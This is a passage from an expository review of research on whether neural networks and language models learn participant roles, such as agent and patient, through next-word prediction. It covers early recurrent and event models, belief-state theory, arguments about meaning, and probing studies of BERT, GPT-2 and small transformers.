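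To make these predictions, the network had to keep track of *boys* as the object of a verb it hadn't reached yet. That is a step towards representing who chases whom, because the sentence mentions the ones chased first. The network failed when its training included the full range of sentences from the start, but it succeeded when Elman began with only simple sentences and then raised the share containing relative clauses to 25%, 50% and finally 75%.

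Elman also examined the hidden activity with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Subject nouns and object nouns occupied different regions, even when the noun was *boy* in both positions. This is evidence that the network represented grammatical roles, but it doesn't establish that the network represented participant roles, because none of its 12 verb forms (such as *chase*, *feed* and *walks*) was like *break*, whose subject can play different parts in the event. Elman also stated that the work did not address meaning.

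### A network with the roles supplied

Some researchers at the time trained networks to identify participant roles directly. Elman objected that this takes categories such as agent and patient for granted and doesn't explain where a learner in the real world would get the labels. In next-word prediction, the target is the word that comes next in the text, so no separate labels are needed. He suggested that children might learn in a similar way, using failed predictions to correct themselves without an adult having to correct them.

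*Learning and Applying Contextual Constraints in Sentence Comprehension* (St. John and McClelland, 1988) describes a network that read a sentence one phrase at a time and kept a running summary of the event in 100 units. To find out what the summary contained, the researchers gave the network a role, such as instrument, and it activated whatever filled that role. They could also give it a participant and get back the role.

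The training data paired each sentence with a complete description of an event. The event for "The teacher ate the soup" could include a spoon, labelled as the instrument. After every phrase, the training procedure corrected the network's answers about the whole event, including participants that the sentence left out.

After 330,000 training sentences, the network filled in the spoon by itself. It also handled reversible sentences such as "The busdriver was given the rose by the teacher". In the training data, the bus driver gave the teacher a rose exactly as often as the teacher gave one to the bus driver, so only the grammar indicated who was giving. Other sentences didn't require grammar. Because Kool-Aid can't stir anything, the network correctly assigned the roles when a schoolgirl stirred Kool-Aid with a spoon, even if the researchers removed all information about word order.

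One of its mistakes shows the weakness of relying on contingencies. Given "The busdriver drank the iced-tea", the network inferred a knife. The bus driver often ate with a knife in the training events, and drinking is similar enough to eating for the association to extend to it. Given "The busdriver rose", the network inferred no instrument. A network can therefore infer a participant that usually goes with a person or a kind of event, even if that participant has no role in the event described.

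St. John and McClelland's small network learned to infer participants that a sentence leaves out. But it had nine units for roles, and its training data included labels for who or what filled them. Without such labels, a next-token model can learn that soup goes with spoons only from text that mentions both.

### Elman and McRae's event model

Computer scientists in the 1970s represented familiar events with scripts, templates that listed, for example, what happens in a restaurant and in what order. But real visits vary too much for a fixed template, and a script doesn't explain how anyone learns it. In *A Model of Event Knowledge*, Elman and the psychologist Ken McRae (2017) instead trained a network on sequences of activities, with no labels such as "restaurant visit" to identify the type of event.

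The network has two sides, joined by a layer of hidden units. The current-activity side has units for possible agents, actions, patients, instruments, recipients and contexts (usually places). These units exchange activation with the hidden units. If the input leaves out the instrument, the hidden units can activate a likely one, which then affects the hidden units, and this continues until the activation settles. The next-activity side has an identical set of units, which the hidden units activate to predict what will happen next. The hidden units also connect to themselves, giving the network a memory of earlier activities.

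*Prediction-Based Learning and Processing of Event Knowledge* (McRae, Brown and Elman, 2019) describes how the network processes each activity in 16 small steps. The input stays on for the first eight steps. It is then removed, and for the last eight the network has to maintain the current activity by itself while predicting the next one. Training corrects errors in both the maintained activity and the prediction during these last eight steps.

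In the best-known simulation, Elman and McRae wrote sequences that covered a visit to a restaurant, cutting wood in a forest with an axe, and two kinds of accident. In one, John or someone else cuts himself with a knife and bleeds. In the other, the tool is an axe and the wound is fatal. The researchers then tested the network on new sequences that didn't mention a tool:

| Test sequence | Tool activated | Predicted result |
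|---|---|---|
| John is in a restaurant; John cuts himself | Knife | He bleeds |
| John is in the forest; John cuts himself | Axe | The wound is fatal |

The tool became active as soon as the network received the place, before anyone had cut anything. The predicted result became active once John cut himself. The network's training had never combined these activities in one event, so it couldn't have recalled either ending from a matching sequence. It had to join two contingencies, that the place predicts the tool and that the tool predicts the injury.

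The prediction was also short-lived. When the next activity was about Mary instead of John, the activation for every consequence of the cut dropped sharply. Psychologists have disagreed about whether readers make this kind of inference, and Elman and McRae suggest that some experiments may have missed it because they tested for it after the topic had changed.

A second simulation combined events more freely. The training sequences included restaurant visits, a romance between John and Mary, and Mary's marriage to Bill. They also included attacks, usually with a gun and occasionally with a knife, but none involved John or Bill. In the test, John and Mary cut steak at a restaurant, and Bill comes in and attacks John. The network predicted that the weapon would be a knife.

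This shows that the situation can outweigh the more common association between attacks and guns. But it is a weaker test of inference than the cutting accident, because the sequence had already mentioned a knife for the steak. A network that favoured recently mentioned objects could have produced the same result. Elman and McRae report that the knife was active from the beginning, before its first mention, so the restaurant setting probably contributed.

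### Comparisons with people

Elman and McRae also gave the network simplified versions of experiments on human readers. Metusalem and colleagues (2012) had measured a brain response called the N400, which is larger when a word fits its context less well. In a simplified example, a skater goes to the podium, the audience applauds, and the skater receives a ___. The expected word, *medal*, produced a small N400, the unrelated word *bleach* produced a large one, and *podium* fell in between. *Podium* doesn't fit the sentence, but podiums are part of the event, so the researchers concluded that readers had partly activated the concept.

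The network showed a similar pattern. By the second activity in the story, it had activated both *medal* and *podium*, but not *bleach*. Both faded when the story turned to the crowd and came back near the end, with *podium* weaker than *medal*. A network trained on prediction can therefore activate something because it belongs to the scene, even when it would be wrong as the next item. This makes roles harder to identify, because activity for *podium* shows that the network has linked it to the event, but not whether the network represents it as a place to stand or a thing to receive.

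Bicknell and colleagues (2010) studied a contingency that depends on two participants at once. People processed *money* faster after "the shopper saved", but *person* faster after "the lifeguard saved". In control conditions, neither the agent nor the verb alone could produce the effect. *On the influence of discourse connectives on the predictions of humans* reports a similar sensitivity in reading times, with people reading "The journalist checked the spelling" faster than "The journalist checked the brakes".

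Elman and McRae trained their network on events in which shoppers usually save money and lifeguards usually save people, as they do in ordinary text. Given *shopper* and *saved*, the network predicted *money*. Given *lifeguard* and *saved*, it favoured *person*, but activity for *money* then gradually rose because saving money is more common overall. Elman and McRae knew of no experiment that had looked for the same late rise in human subjects, so it is a testable prediction.

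Simple association explains this result less easily than it explains the link between restaurants and knives. A network that added up one association for *lifeguard* and another for *saved* might get the right answer, but those associations wouldn't indicate that the lifeguard was the one doing the saving. A test would also have to include lifeguards being saved to show that the network uses the role.

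For their last simulation, Elman and McRae asked volunteers to list the steps in 81 events, such as fixing a flat tyre or going to a picnic. McRae and colleagues report that no two people gave the same list for any event. After training on 23 lists for the tyre, the network received a starting step and then used each of its own predictions as the next input. It produced a sensible sequence of repair steps that matched none of the lists exactly. For the picnic, where people can eat, swim and play in any order, it produced only a bare outline in which people arrive, put out the food, sit and eat, pack up and leave.

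The network had therefore learned something about how one situation leads to another, as well as who and what tends to be involved. Its predictions depended on both earlier activities and the current one. McRae and colleagues note that it learned statistical regularities, not causality as such.

### Whether the roles were built in

According to Elman and McRae, the groups of units labelled agent, patient, instrument and so on in their diagram do not affect how their network learns, although they look like the kind of design Elman criticised in 1991. Every input unit is as different from the others in its group as from those in any other group, so the network would learn in the same way if all the units were shuffled and the labels removed. It has to learn that *knife* and *axe* behave alike.

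That answers only part of the objection. The network receives a whole activity at once, with no word order to show who did what. If John had a single unit, "Bill attacks John" and "John attacks Bill" would switch on the same three units, and the network could not tell them apart. The separate groups imply that John has one unit as an agent and another as a patient. Nguyen (2024), in *A Review of Mechanistic Models of Event Comprehension*, also reads the model this way. He writes its input in the form "agent=John" and concludes that the model receives the links between roles and participants ready-made.

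So the units distinguish agents from patients without labelling the roles. Nobody tells the network that all agents have something in common, but in every activity, the choice of unit already determines whether John is attacking or under attack. This is close to the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, in which "John as agent" and "John as patient" are unrelated features. The network would have to learn from experience that the two units stand for the same man.

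Nguyen also notes that the experimenters marked the boundaries between events. McRae and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot process passives or sentences like "Before doing X, they did Y". Something outside the model has to work out the participants and the order of events first.

The network differs from a language model in two other ways. It predicts activities, not words, so each prediction concerns a complete event with its participants already sorted. Its training also isn't purely predictive, because half of the target is the current activity. An ordinary simple recurrent network lacks this target and, according to McRae and colleagues, isn't designed to learn which participants occur together in the current activity. This extra training could therefore partly explain why the network inferred the knife. Researchers have since tested whether large language models, which learn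 from text without this extra training, also infer unmentioned instruments.

Elman's early networks and the recurrent networks that Davis and Altmann later trained on text alone are closer comparisons for the question of whether roles can emerge from word prediction. Their input contains no agent or patient units, so any information about roles has to come from the words and their order.

Nguyen describes a study by Chen and colleagues (2021) in which standard recurrent networks could not adequately assign unfamiliar participants to roles the networks had already learned. Someone who hears "Alice ordered a tea from Bob" can tell that Alice is the customer and Bob is the barista, without having heard of either before. Knowing which participants usually go together doesn't help when the names are new, so the task tests whether a network has learned general roles or only familiar pairings.

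### Role assignment as prediction

Altmann and Mirković argued in 2009 that assigning a role is a kind of prediction. On their view, when a reader reaches "the shopper saved", expecting money rather than a drowning swimmer is what it means to treat the next noun as the thing saved. There is then no separate step to explain in which the reader opens a slot called *patient* and fills it.

The view suits networks like Elman's, which contain no slots but still form different expectations after different agents and verbs. It also fits experiments on people. *Event Knowledge Modulates Real‐Time Mental Representations of Object State‐Change* says there is "robust" evidence that readers use knowledge of events to update their expectations, and cites work on typical agents, patients and places.

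Reversible sentences are harder for this account to explain. In "The tiger punched the panther", either animal could be the victim, so expectations about which animal normally gets punched don't show which one was. A defender could reply that the roles still affect later predictions, such as which animal will have a bruise, so swapping the animals should swap those predictions too.

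## Does good prediction require a model of the situation?

Later sentences in a story can depend on who punched whom, so a network that loses track of this will predict them badly. In its general form, this is the main theoretical reason to expect language models to learn about roles and world states without labels:

1. People write text about situations, real or imagined.
2. What they write next depends partly on the situation.
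3. Reaching the lowest possible loss therefore requires whatever the text so far reveals about the situation that affects what comes next.
4. Training brings a model close enough to that loss.
5. So the model comes to encode that information.

It is hard to deny that text depends on situations, even though people also write lies, jokes and random passwords. Zhu adds that a model can learn different things from next-token prediction, depending on what information is already in the text. After "Doris gave the book to Cary", the next sentence may describe a consequence of the action. If instead Doris has the book at noon and Cary has it at one o'clock, the next sentence may describe the action that explains the change.

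The claim about the lowest loss needs more care. Text rarely settles everything about a situation, so the ideal prediction is a weighted average over the situations (s) that the text allows:

p(next token | text) = Σₛ p(s | text) · p(next token | s, text)

If a story makes it 80% likely that Cary still has the book, a predictor should give 80% of the weight to the predictions that fit that situation. Details that never affect the wording, such as which hand Doris used, don't change the resulting prediction. Even a perfect predictor would therefore need only a partial record of the situation.

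### Belief states

The clearest support for the claim comes from processes much simpler than language. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce a token at each step. To predict the tokens as well as possible, an observer who sees only the tokens has to keep a belief state, which is a set of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and update it after every token.

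One of their examples produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states: a 0 is due, a 1 is due, or a random digit is due. Suppose an observer knows the rules but starts watching at an unknown point, so each state has a probability of 1/3. The first digit is 1. A process that was due to produce 1 would certainly have done so, while one due to produce a random digit had only a 50% chance. The first explanation is therefore twice as likely, which makes it 2/3 likely that a random digit is due next and 1/3 likely that a 0 is. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

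| Digits seen | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random digit is due | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next digit is equally uncertain after "1, 0" and after "0, 1", but a predictor must distinguish the two histories to predict later digits well. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, "1, 0, 0" must continue with 1 and "0, 1, 0" with 0. A predictor that had merged the histories would have to guess. Training that scores only the next token can therefore reward a network for keeping information it doesn't yet need to predict the next token.

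An earlier proof shows that recurrent networks must keep such information to predict as well as possible. The proof doesn't cover transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep it too. They trained a small transformer on another process with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then produces the letter matching its state 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

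An observer of this process never becomes certain of its state. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees the letter A should believe the state is A with 85% probability, and each of the others with 7.5%. If B comes next, the probabilities become 36% for A, 59% for B and 5% for C. Each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle with one corner for each state, and the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's hidden states, which had 64 numbers each, to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs between inputs and fitted the map again, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

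In that process, different beliefs also give different next-token predictions, so the fractal could just reflect the network's output. Another experiment used repeating groups of two random digits and a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of the 36 possible belief states for this process give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept more information than it needed for its next prediction, although the map worked only when the researchers combined the hidden states from all layers. They didn't test whether the network used the beliefs to make its predictions.

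These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for language would be far too large for a model's hidden states, so a language model would have to compress it. The theory doesn't yet specify what the model would discard. It might discard information about roles if that information rarely affects the text.

### The octopus

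Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey, which concerns something outside language. Training on text gives the system the expressions but not what speakers use them to convey.

In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk, and when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. Then she reports that a bear is chasing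 her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here because it can't connect the words to bears and sticks.

Current chatbots give sensible answers to requests like this, which counts against the prediction that failure would reveal the missing meaning. But they are an imperfect test of it, because developers train them on much more than two people's messages and use other methods in addition to next-token prediction. A good answer also doesn't supply the link between the word *coconut* and coconuts that Bender and Koller say is missing.

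The disagreement about participant roles is smaller than it looks. Bender and Koller allow that a system could perhaps learn "semantic dependency graphs" from text alone. These are diagrams of how the parts of a sentence relate, including who did what to whom. But they don't count such diagrams as meaning, because the diagrams connect words only to other words. The octopus might learn that the builder is the agent and the catapult is the thing built without knowing what a catapult is. Whether next-token prediction teaches these roles is a separate question from whether learning them counts as understanding.

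Critics have also questioned whether text is as cut off from the world as the story suggests. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub and must then run a program. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that the tests provide some connection to what the code does, but only for a learner whose developer has equipped it to recognise them. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, concluded that there was no definitive reason to think future models could not understand language, and no guarantee that they would.

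### What text can teach in principle

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) make the argument about unit tests mathematical in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagine a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If each expression keeps the same value in every context, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent by asking a finite number of questions.

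This can become impossible when values depend on context. The paper's counterexample is a family of programs that check whether a number is below a secret limit, which may be infinite. The limit could always lie above the largest number the learner has tried, so the learner can never establish that there is no limit.

Natural language depends on context constantly: "she" refers to different people, and "the tiger" can be an attacker in one sentence and a victim in the next. But the proof requires the learner to answer perfectly for numbers of any size. If the numbers have a known maximum, the learner can find the limit quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A language model can predict likely texts without being right about every possible one, so the result restricts perfect understanding more than it restricts learning roles.

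Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reached a more positive conclusion about entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. For example, "The chef sliced the bread with a knife" entails "The chef used a knife". The paper considers speakers who pick at random from all the sentences they believe. After saying sentence x, they are exactly as likely to say y as to repeat x if and only if x entails y. Every entailment could therefore be worked out from the probabilities of an ideal model of their speech. The paper proves a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief.

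Ordinary models are far from ideal, and they won't become ideal by counting sentences. The paper estimates that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many. A model that learns entailment must therefore generalise from sentences that share parts.

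Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on GPT-2, Llama 2 and other models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* In theory, speakers should avoid an entailed sentence because it adds nothing new. On the main test sets, however, the models gave entailed sentences higher scores than others. When the researchers reversed the test, it detected entailment better than chance, and models that predicted text more accurately generally did better. It also worked on sentences involving passives and on pairs like "gave Cary the book" and "gave the book to Cary", which are closely related to the question of roles.

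The likely reason is that people repeat themselves, for example when they explain something. In samples from books, news and websites, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. So text carries information about how the situations its sentences describe relate to each other, but in a form that depends on people's habits. Some of the models' success may also come from words that the two sentences share.

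### From the lowest loss to real training

The proofs describe ideal predictors, which real training does not produce. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training itself has a weakness, because a model that always sees the correct text so far can use local patterns to avoid reasoning about the whole task. This summary of their argument comes from *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

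A model that learns to write out routes through a maze may have to plan the whole route to get the first turn right. Many later turns are easier because the text already contains the correct start, so the model can get most of its tokens right by learning to follow corridors. Similarly, once a story has named the animal with the bruise, the model can mention that animal again without working out who punched whom.

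One possible remedy is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Shai and colleagues point out that doing this optimally would require the same belief states as optimal next-token prediction. Any advantage must therefore come from what models learn when they don't reach the lowest possible loss.

Zhong and colleagues compared next-token training with training on four tokens at once, using small transformers that learned to navigate networks of 100 locations. They measured how similar the hidden states were for different routes that had the same goal and the same next position. The rest of the journey was the same problem on each route, so a compact record of the situation would look much the same. On random networks, the average similarity was 0.29 after next-token training and 0.44 after four-token training, where 1 would mean that the hidden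 states pointed in the same direction. The lower figure doesn't show that the next-token model had lost its position, because the model may have kept information about the route already taken as well.

Predicting further ahead also caused a new kind of error. In a very simple model, the training data contained two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Next-token training taught the model only the steps in these routes. Training it to predict two tokens ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurred in the data. This happened because the model was learning that A leads to E in two steps, and D leads to E just as C does. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by also training the model's predicted hidden states to match its actual later ones. In a story, the equivalent mistake would be to predict the right ending through an event that couldn't have happened.

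The loss doesn't fully determine what a network learns. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. A network would need 242 dimensions (independent directions in its activity) to track every combination of hidden states, but only 10 to track the five processes separately. The trained networks used about 11.

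The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate tracking no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still learned this approach first and added dimensions later. A bias toward separate parts would help a network form the reusable roles that Fodor and Pylyshyn believed systematic thought requires. But participants in an event aren't independent, since who gets bitten depends on who bites. The networks initially left out dependencies of this kind.

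Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee an encoding that researchers could find. Beckmann and Queloz point out that one can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. Models can memorise passages and use statistics about short word sequences alongside more general methods. In some experiments, networks memorised their training data long before they switched to a general solution. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the groups of three digits perfectly, but whose belief states can't be read out with a linear map. A network with the lowest possible loss must behave as if it had the relevant information, but a simple probe may not be able to read that information from its representations.

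### When the words already reveal the roles

The incentive to learn roles from grammar may be especially weak, because the words alone usually reveal who did what. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took verbs with their subjects and objects from real sentences, removed the grammatical endings, and put the two nouns in random order. They then asked 484 English and Russian speakers which noun was the agent. People were right about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian. A neural network doing a similar task in 30 languages had a median accuracy of 87%.

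The researchers concluded that grammar is needed to tell agent from patient in at most 10–15% of natural sentences. The true share may be lower, since readers usually also have context. The study also left out clauses with pronouns, which the researchers expect to be even easier.

Guessing who did what from the meanings of the words alone takes some knowledge of events. A traveller is usually more likely than a map to be an agent, but if the verb is *baffled*, the map probably baffled the traveller. A model could learn this as a statistical association, like the link between restaurants and knives, without any general idea of an agent. That method fails on reversible sentences, such as "Ray helped Lu", where either person could be the helper, and on sentences about unusual events.

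Evidence suggests that language models learn to use word order. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to tell subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2. For typical nouns, such as a chef who chops an onion, the probes succeeded from the earliest layers. When the researchers swapped the nouns to get "The onion chopped the chef", the probes still identified the subject, but only in later layers, where the models had combined information from the whole sentence. The probes tested grammatical roles, so these results don't show that the models also represent the agent of a passive sentence.

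To estimate the incentive to learn roles, suppose that one token in 200 depends on a role that no other cue reveals, and that a model without grammar gives two animals a probability of 0.5 each. Its loss on each of these tokens is one bit (−log₂ 0.5 = 1), so learning the roles would save an average of 1/200, or 0.005, bits per token over all the text. If the model's overall loss were 3 bits per token, this would reduce it by less than 0.2%.

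A shortcut could capture much of even this small gain. Suppose the rule "the first noun is the agent" gives the right answer for 90% of these tokens. A model that gave the rule's answer a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 0.47 bits on them, instead of one bit. Learning the rest of the grammar, including passives, would then save only another 0.0023 bits per token, averaged over all tokens.

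Even if only one token in 200 depends on a participant role, a training run of a trillion tokens would contain five billion such tokens, and a batch of a million would contain about 5,000. These would tend to push the weights in a consistent direction, because the same grammar applies whether a sentence is about tigers or chefs, while the effects of details specific to each sentence would largely cancel out. As the model learns the more common patterns, the rare cases also make up a larger share of the loss it can still reduce. A model with limited capacity might still use that capacity for other patterns that reduce the loss more.

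Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested whether a network can learn from a weak signal of this general kind. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. Each token carried about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the current direction. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text, without labelling the directions.

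A probe on the new network identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process. The probe scored 52% on a network trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven directions, so most of the success came from recognising the directions and only a little from learning the order of the ring.

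The planted signal was still about 14 to 29 times as large as the 0.005 bits assumed for roles, though evidence about a hidden state and a reduction in loss are different quantities. But a trillion-token training run would have nearly 10,000 times as much text. Ordinary training can therefore plausibly teach a model to work out roles from grammar, but the incentive is weak enough that the model might learn a shortcut instead.

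## Evidence inside models on who did what to whom

In 2019 Ian Tenney and colleagues showed that probes could read participant roles from the hidden states of models like BERT. But researchers often run such tests on natural text, and Denning and colleagues point out that a probe can often find the agent there without using the grammar. Three more recent studies address harder questions about what models learn from prediction, and their results seem at first to conflict.

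### Which sentences look alike to a model

Denning and colleagues wrote 94 active sentences in which either person could plausibly be the agent, and made four new versions of each. For "The lawyer saved the author", the versions were:

| New version | Same roles? | Same syntax? |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | Yes | Yes |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Yes | No |
| The author saved the lawyer | No | Yes |
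| The attorney was rescued by the writer | No | No |

If a model's hidden states mainly reflected who did what to whom, "The lawyer saved the author" would be closer to its passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", than to "The author saved the lawyer". The researchers measured closeness with cosine similarity, after rescaling each unit by its usual activity so that a few very active units couldn't dominate.

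In BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the sentence with swapped roles was closer to the original than the passive was. The estimated chance of finding this pattern in a randomly chosen set of sentences was 95–100% in BERT and 77–91% in Llama 2.

People did the opposite. On a scale from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical), 117 participants rated the passive as much more similar to the original than the swapped sentence was. They rated the swapped sentence about as low as the version in which everything had changed.

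The models' result shows that roles have less influence on the hidden states than syntax does. It doesn't show that the roles are missing. In the earlier tensor-product example, "the tiger punched the panther" was (3, 1, 4, −2) and the opposite attack was (3, −1, 4, 2). Suppose a network adds a fifth number for the syntax, which is 6 for active sentences and −6 for passive ones:

| Sentence | Hidden state | Similarity to the top row |
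|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | (3, 1, 4, −2, 6) | 1.00 |
| The panther punched the tiger | (3, −1, 4, 2, 6) | 0.85 |
| The panther was punched by the tiger | (3, 1, 4, −2, −6) | −0.09 |

By this measure, the sentence describing the opposite attack looks almost the same as the original, and the passive sentence looks unrelated to it. But the first four numbers still identify the attacker exactly.

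Wording may also explain part of the result. The swapped sentence contains exactly the same words as the original, whereas the passive adds *was* and *by*. The models were clearly sensitive to wording, because they placed both sentences closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which keeps the roles and syntax but changes the nouns and verb.

### Searching the hidden units and attention heads

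In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for roles in any part of the network, however small. The sentences from the first experiment were too easy for this, because a classifier could succeed by checking only the order of the nouns and the presence of *by*. If two sentences mention the nouns in opposite orders and only one contains *by*, the roles must match.

The new set had 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 structures. They included "The man gave the woman the milk", "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman" and "The woman was given the milk by the man". Each structure also had a version in which the woman was the giver. (Denning and colleagues call the person who receives the milk the patient, although many linguists would call that role the goal.)

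The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict, from the difference between two sentences' hidden states, whether the same person was giving in both. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two. At many layers, accuracy was above the 0.50 expected from guessing, but mostly below 0.60. It was highest at layer 5 of GPT-2, where it averaged somewhere between 0.59 and 0.67. Accuracy at that layer ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which two structures the researchers held back, so what the classifier learned worked for some structures and failed for others.

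Comparing two sentences is harder for a linear classifier than naming the agent in one. If one number in the hidden state is 1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does, subtracting one sentence's number from the other's gives 0 for a matching pair and either 2 or −2 for a mismatched one. No single cut-off separates 0 from both 2 and −2, so the classifier would work only if the mismatched pairs were always in the same order. Low accuracy on this task is therefore only weak evidence against a simple code for the agent.

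The attention heads gave a clearer result. For each of BERT's 144 heads, the researchers trained a classifier on the attention weights between the verb and the nouns. One head in layer 11 reached an accuracy of 0.79, which barely changed with the number of grammatical differences between the sentences. By comparison, 70.3% of the human participants rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles. The comparison is only rough because the researchers didn't ask participants to identify the giver.

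In this head, both the verb and the word *milk* attended more to the agent than to the person receiving the milk. The pattern held in most of the structures, wherever the agent appeared in the sentence. The 0.79 is the highest of 144 scores, so it is slightly inflated, but many other heads also did better than chance.

The attention result is limited as evidence about next-token prediction because it comes only from BERT, which learned to predict masked words. The researchers left the other models out of that analysis because their heads can't attend to later words. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence about such heads in next-token models. In some heads, the word *by* in a passive attends strongly to the verb, which suggests that information about the verb moves to *by* and then to the beginning of the agent phrase. But an attention pattern shows only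 where a head gets information from, not how later parts of the network use it.

The hidden-unit tests are also limited, because they mainly read one token per sentence, the full stop in the next-token models and a special opening token in BERT. They could miss information about the agent that a model might keep in the hidden state of the noun itself. When Papadimitriou and colleagues probed nouns directly in GPT-2, they could identify the subject even after swapping the nouns so that the sentence described an unlikely event.

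### Small models trained from scratch

Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small next-token models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, then tested whether they could answer questions about roles. For example, a model given the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?" had to mark where the answer began and ended. The researchers scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

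The experiment compared three versions of each model. The "untrained" version had random weights in its transformer layers. The "frozen" version kept the weights it had learned from prediction. In the fully tuned version, training on the questions could change every weight.

| Size without embeddings | Untrained | Frozen | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million parameters | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
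| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Prediction training therefore added between 12 and 19 points. Its contribution fell from 60% of what full tuning achieved in the smallest model to 47% in the two largest, because larger models gained more from tuning.

Even in the frozen models, training on the questions could still change the embedding of every word in the vocabulary, as well as the final layer that picks the answer. Griffiths and Musolesi allowed this because their input had a special marker between the question and the sentence, and the models hadn't been trained on that use of it. New embeddings can't separate the biter from the bitten by themselves, but they can change what goes into the frozen layers, and might make those layers compute something useful that they didn't compute before.

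In a stricter control, only the marker's embedding and the answer layer could change. This removed most of the gain:

| Size without embeddings | Gain with all embeddings trainable | Gain with only the marker trainable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million parameters | 12 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 14 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 18 | 2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 19 | 3.6 |

Only the gains in the two larger models were statistically significant. This control may be too strict, since one marker gives a small model very little room to adjust to the question format. Griffiths and Musolesi therefore also trained probes on the hidden states of the unmodified models. These scored between 10 and 26, depending on the model and layer. When the researchers repeated such tests throughout training, probes on the embeddings scored about 10 points lower than probes on the transformer layers. So the layers add information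 about roles beyond the words alone, but considerably less than the 12 to 19 points suggest.

The questions were also about natural sentences, not reversible ones. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", a model could answer "Who took a walk?" by choosing the only animal. The scores can't show whether a model guessed this way or understood the grammar.

### Agent neurons that matter less in larger models

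Griffiths and Musolesi next searched the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, for individual neurons whose activity differed between roles. They then set the weights of the "agent neurons" to zero and measured how the score changed on questions whose answer was the agent.

| Model | Change in agent score |
|---|---|
| Their own, 0.4 million parameters | −2.9 |
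| Their own, 3.2 million | −1.9 |
| Their own, 18.9 million | +1.9 |
| Their own, 56.7 million | +14.4 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | −9.4 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 |

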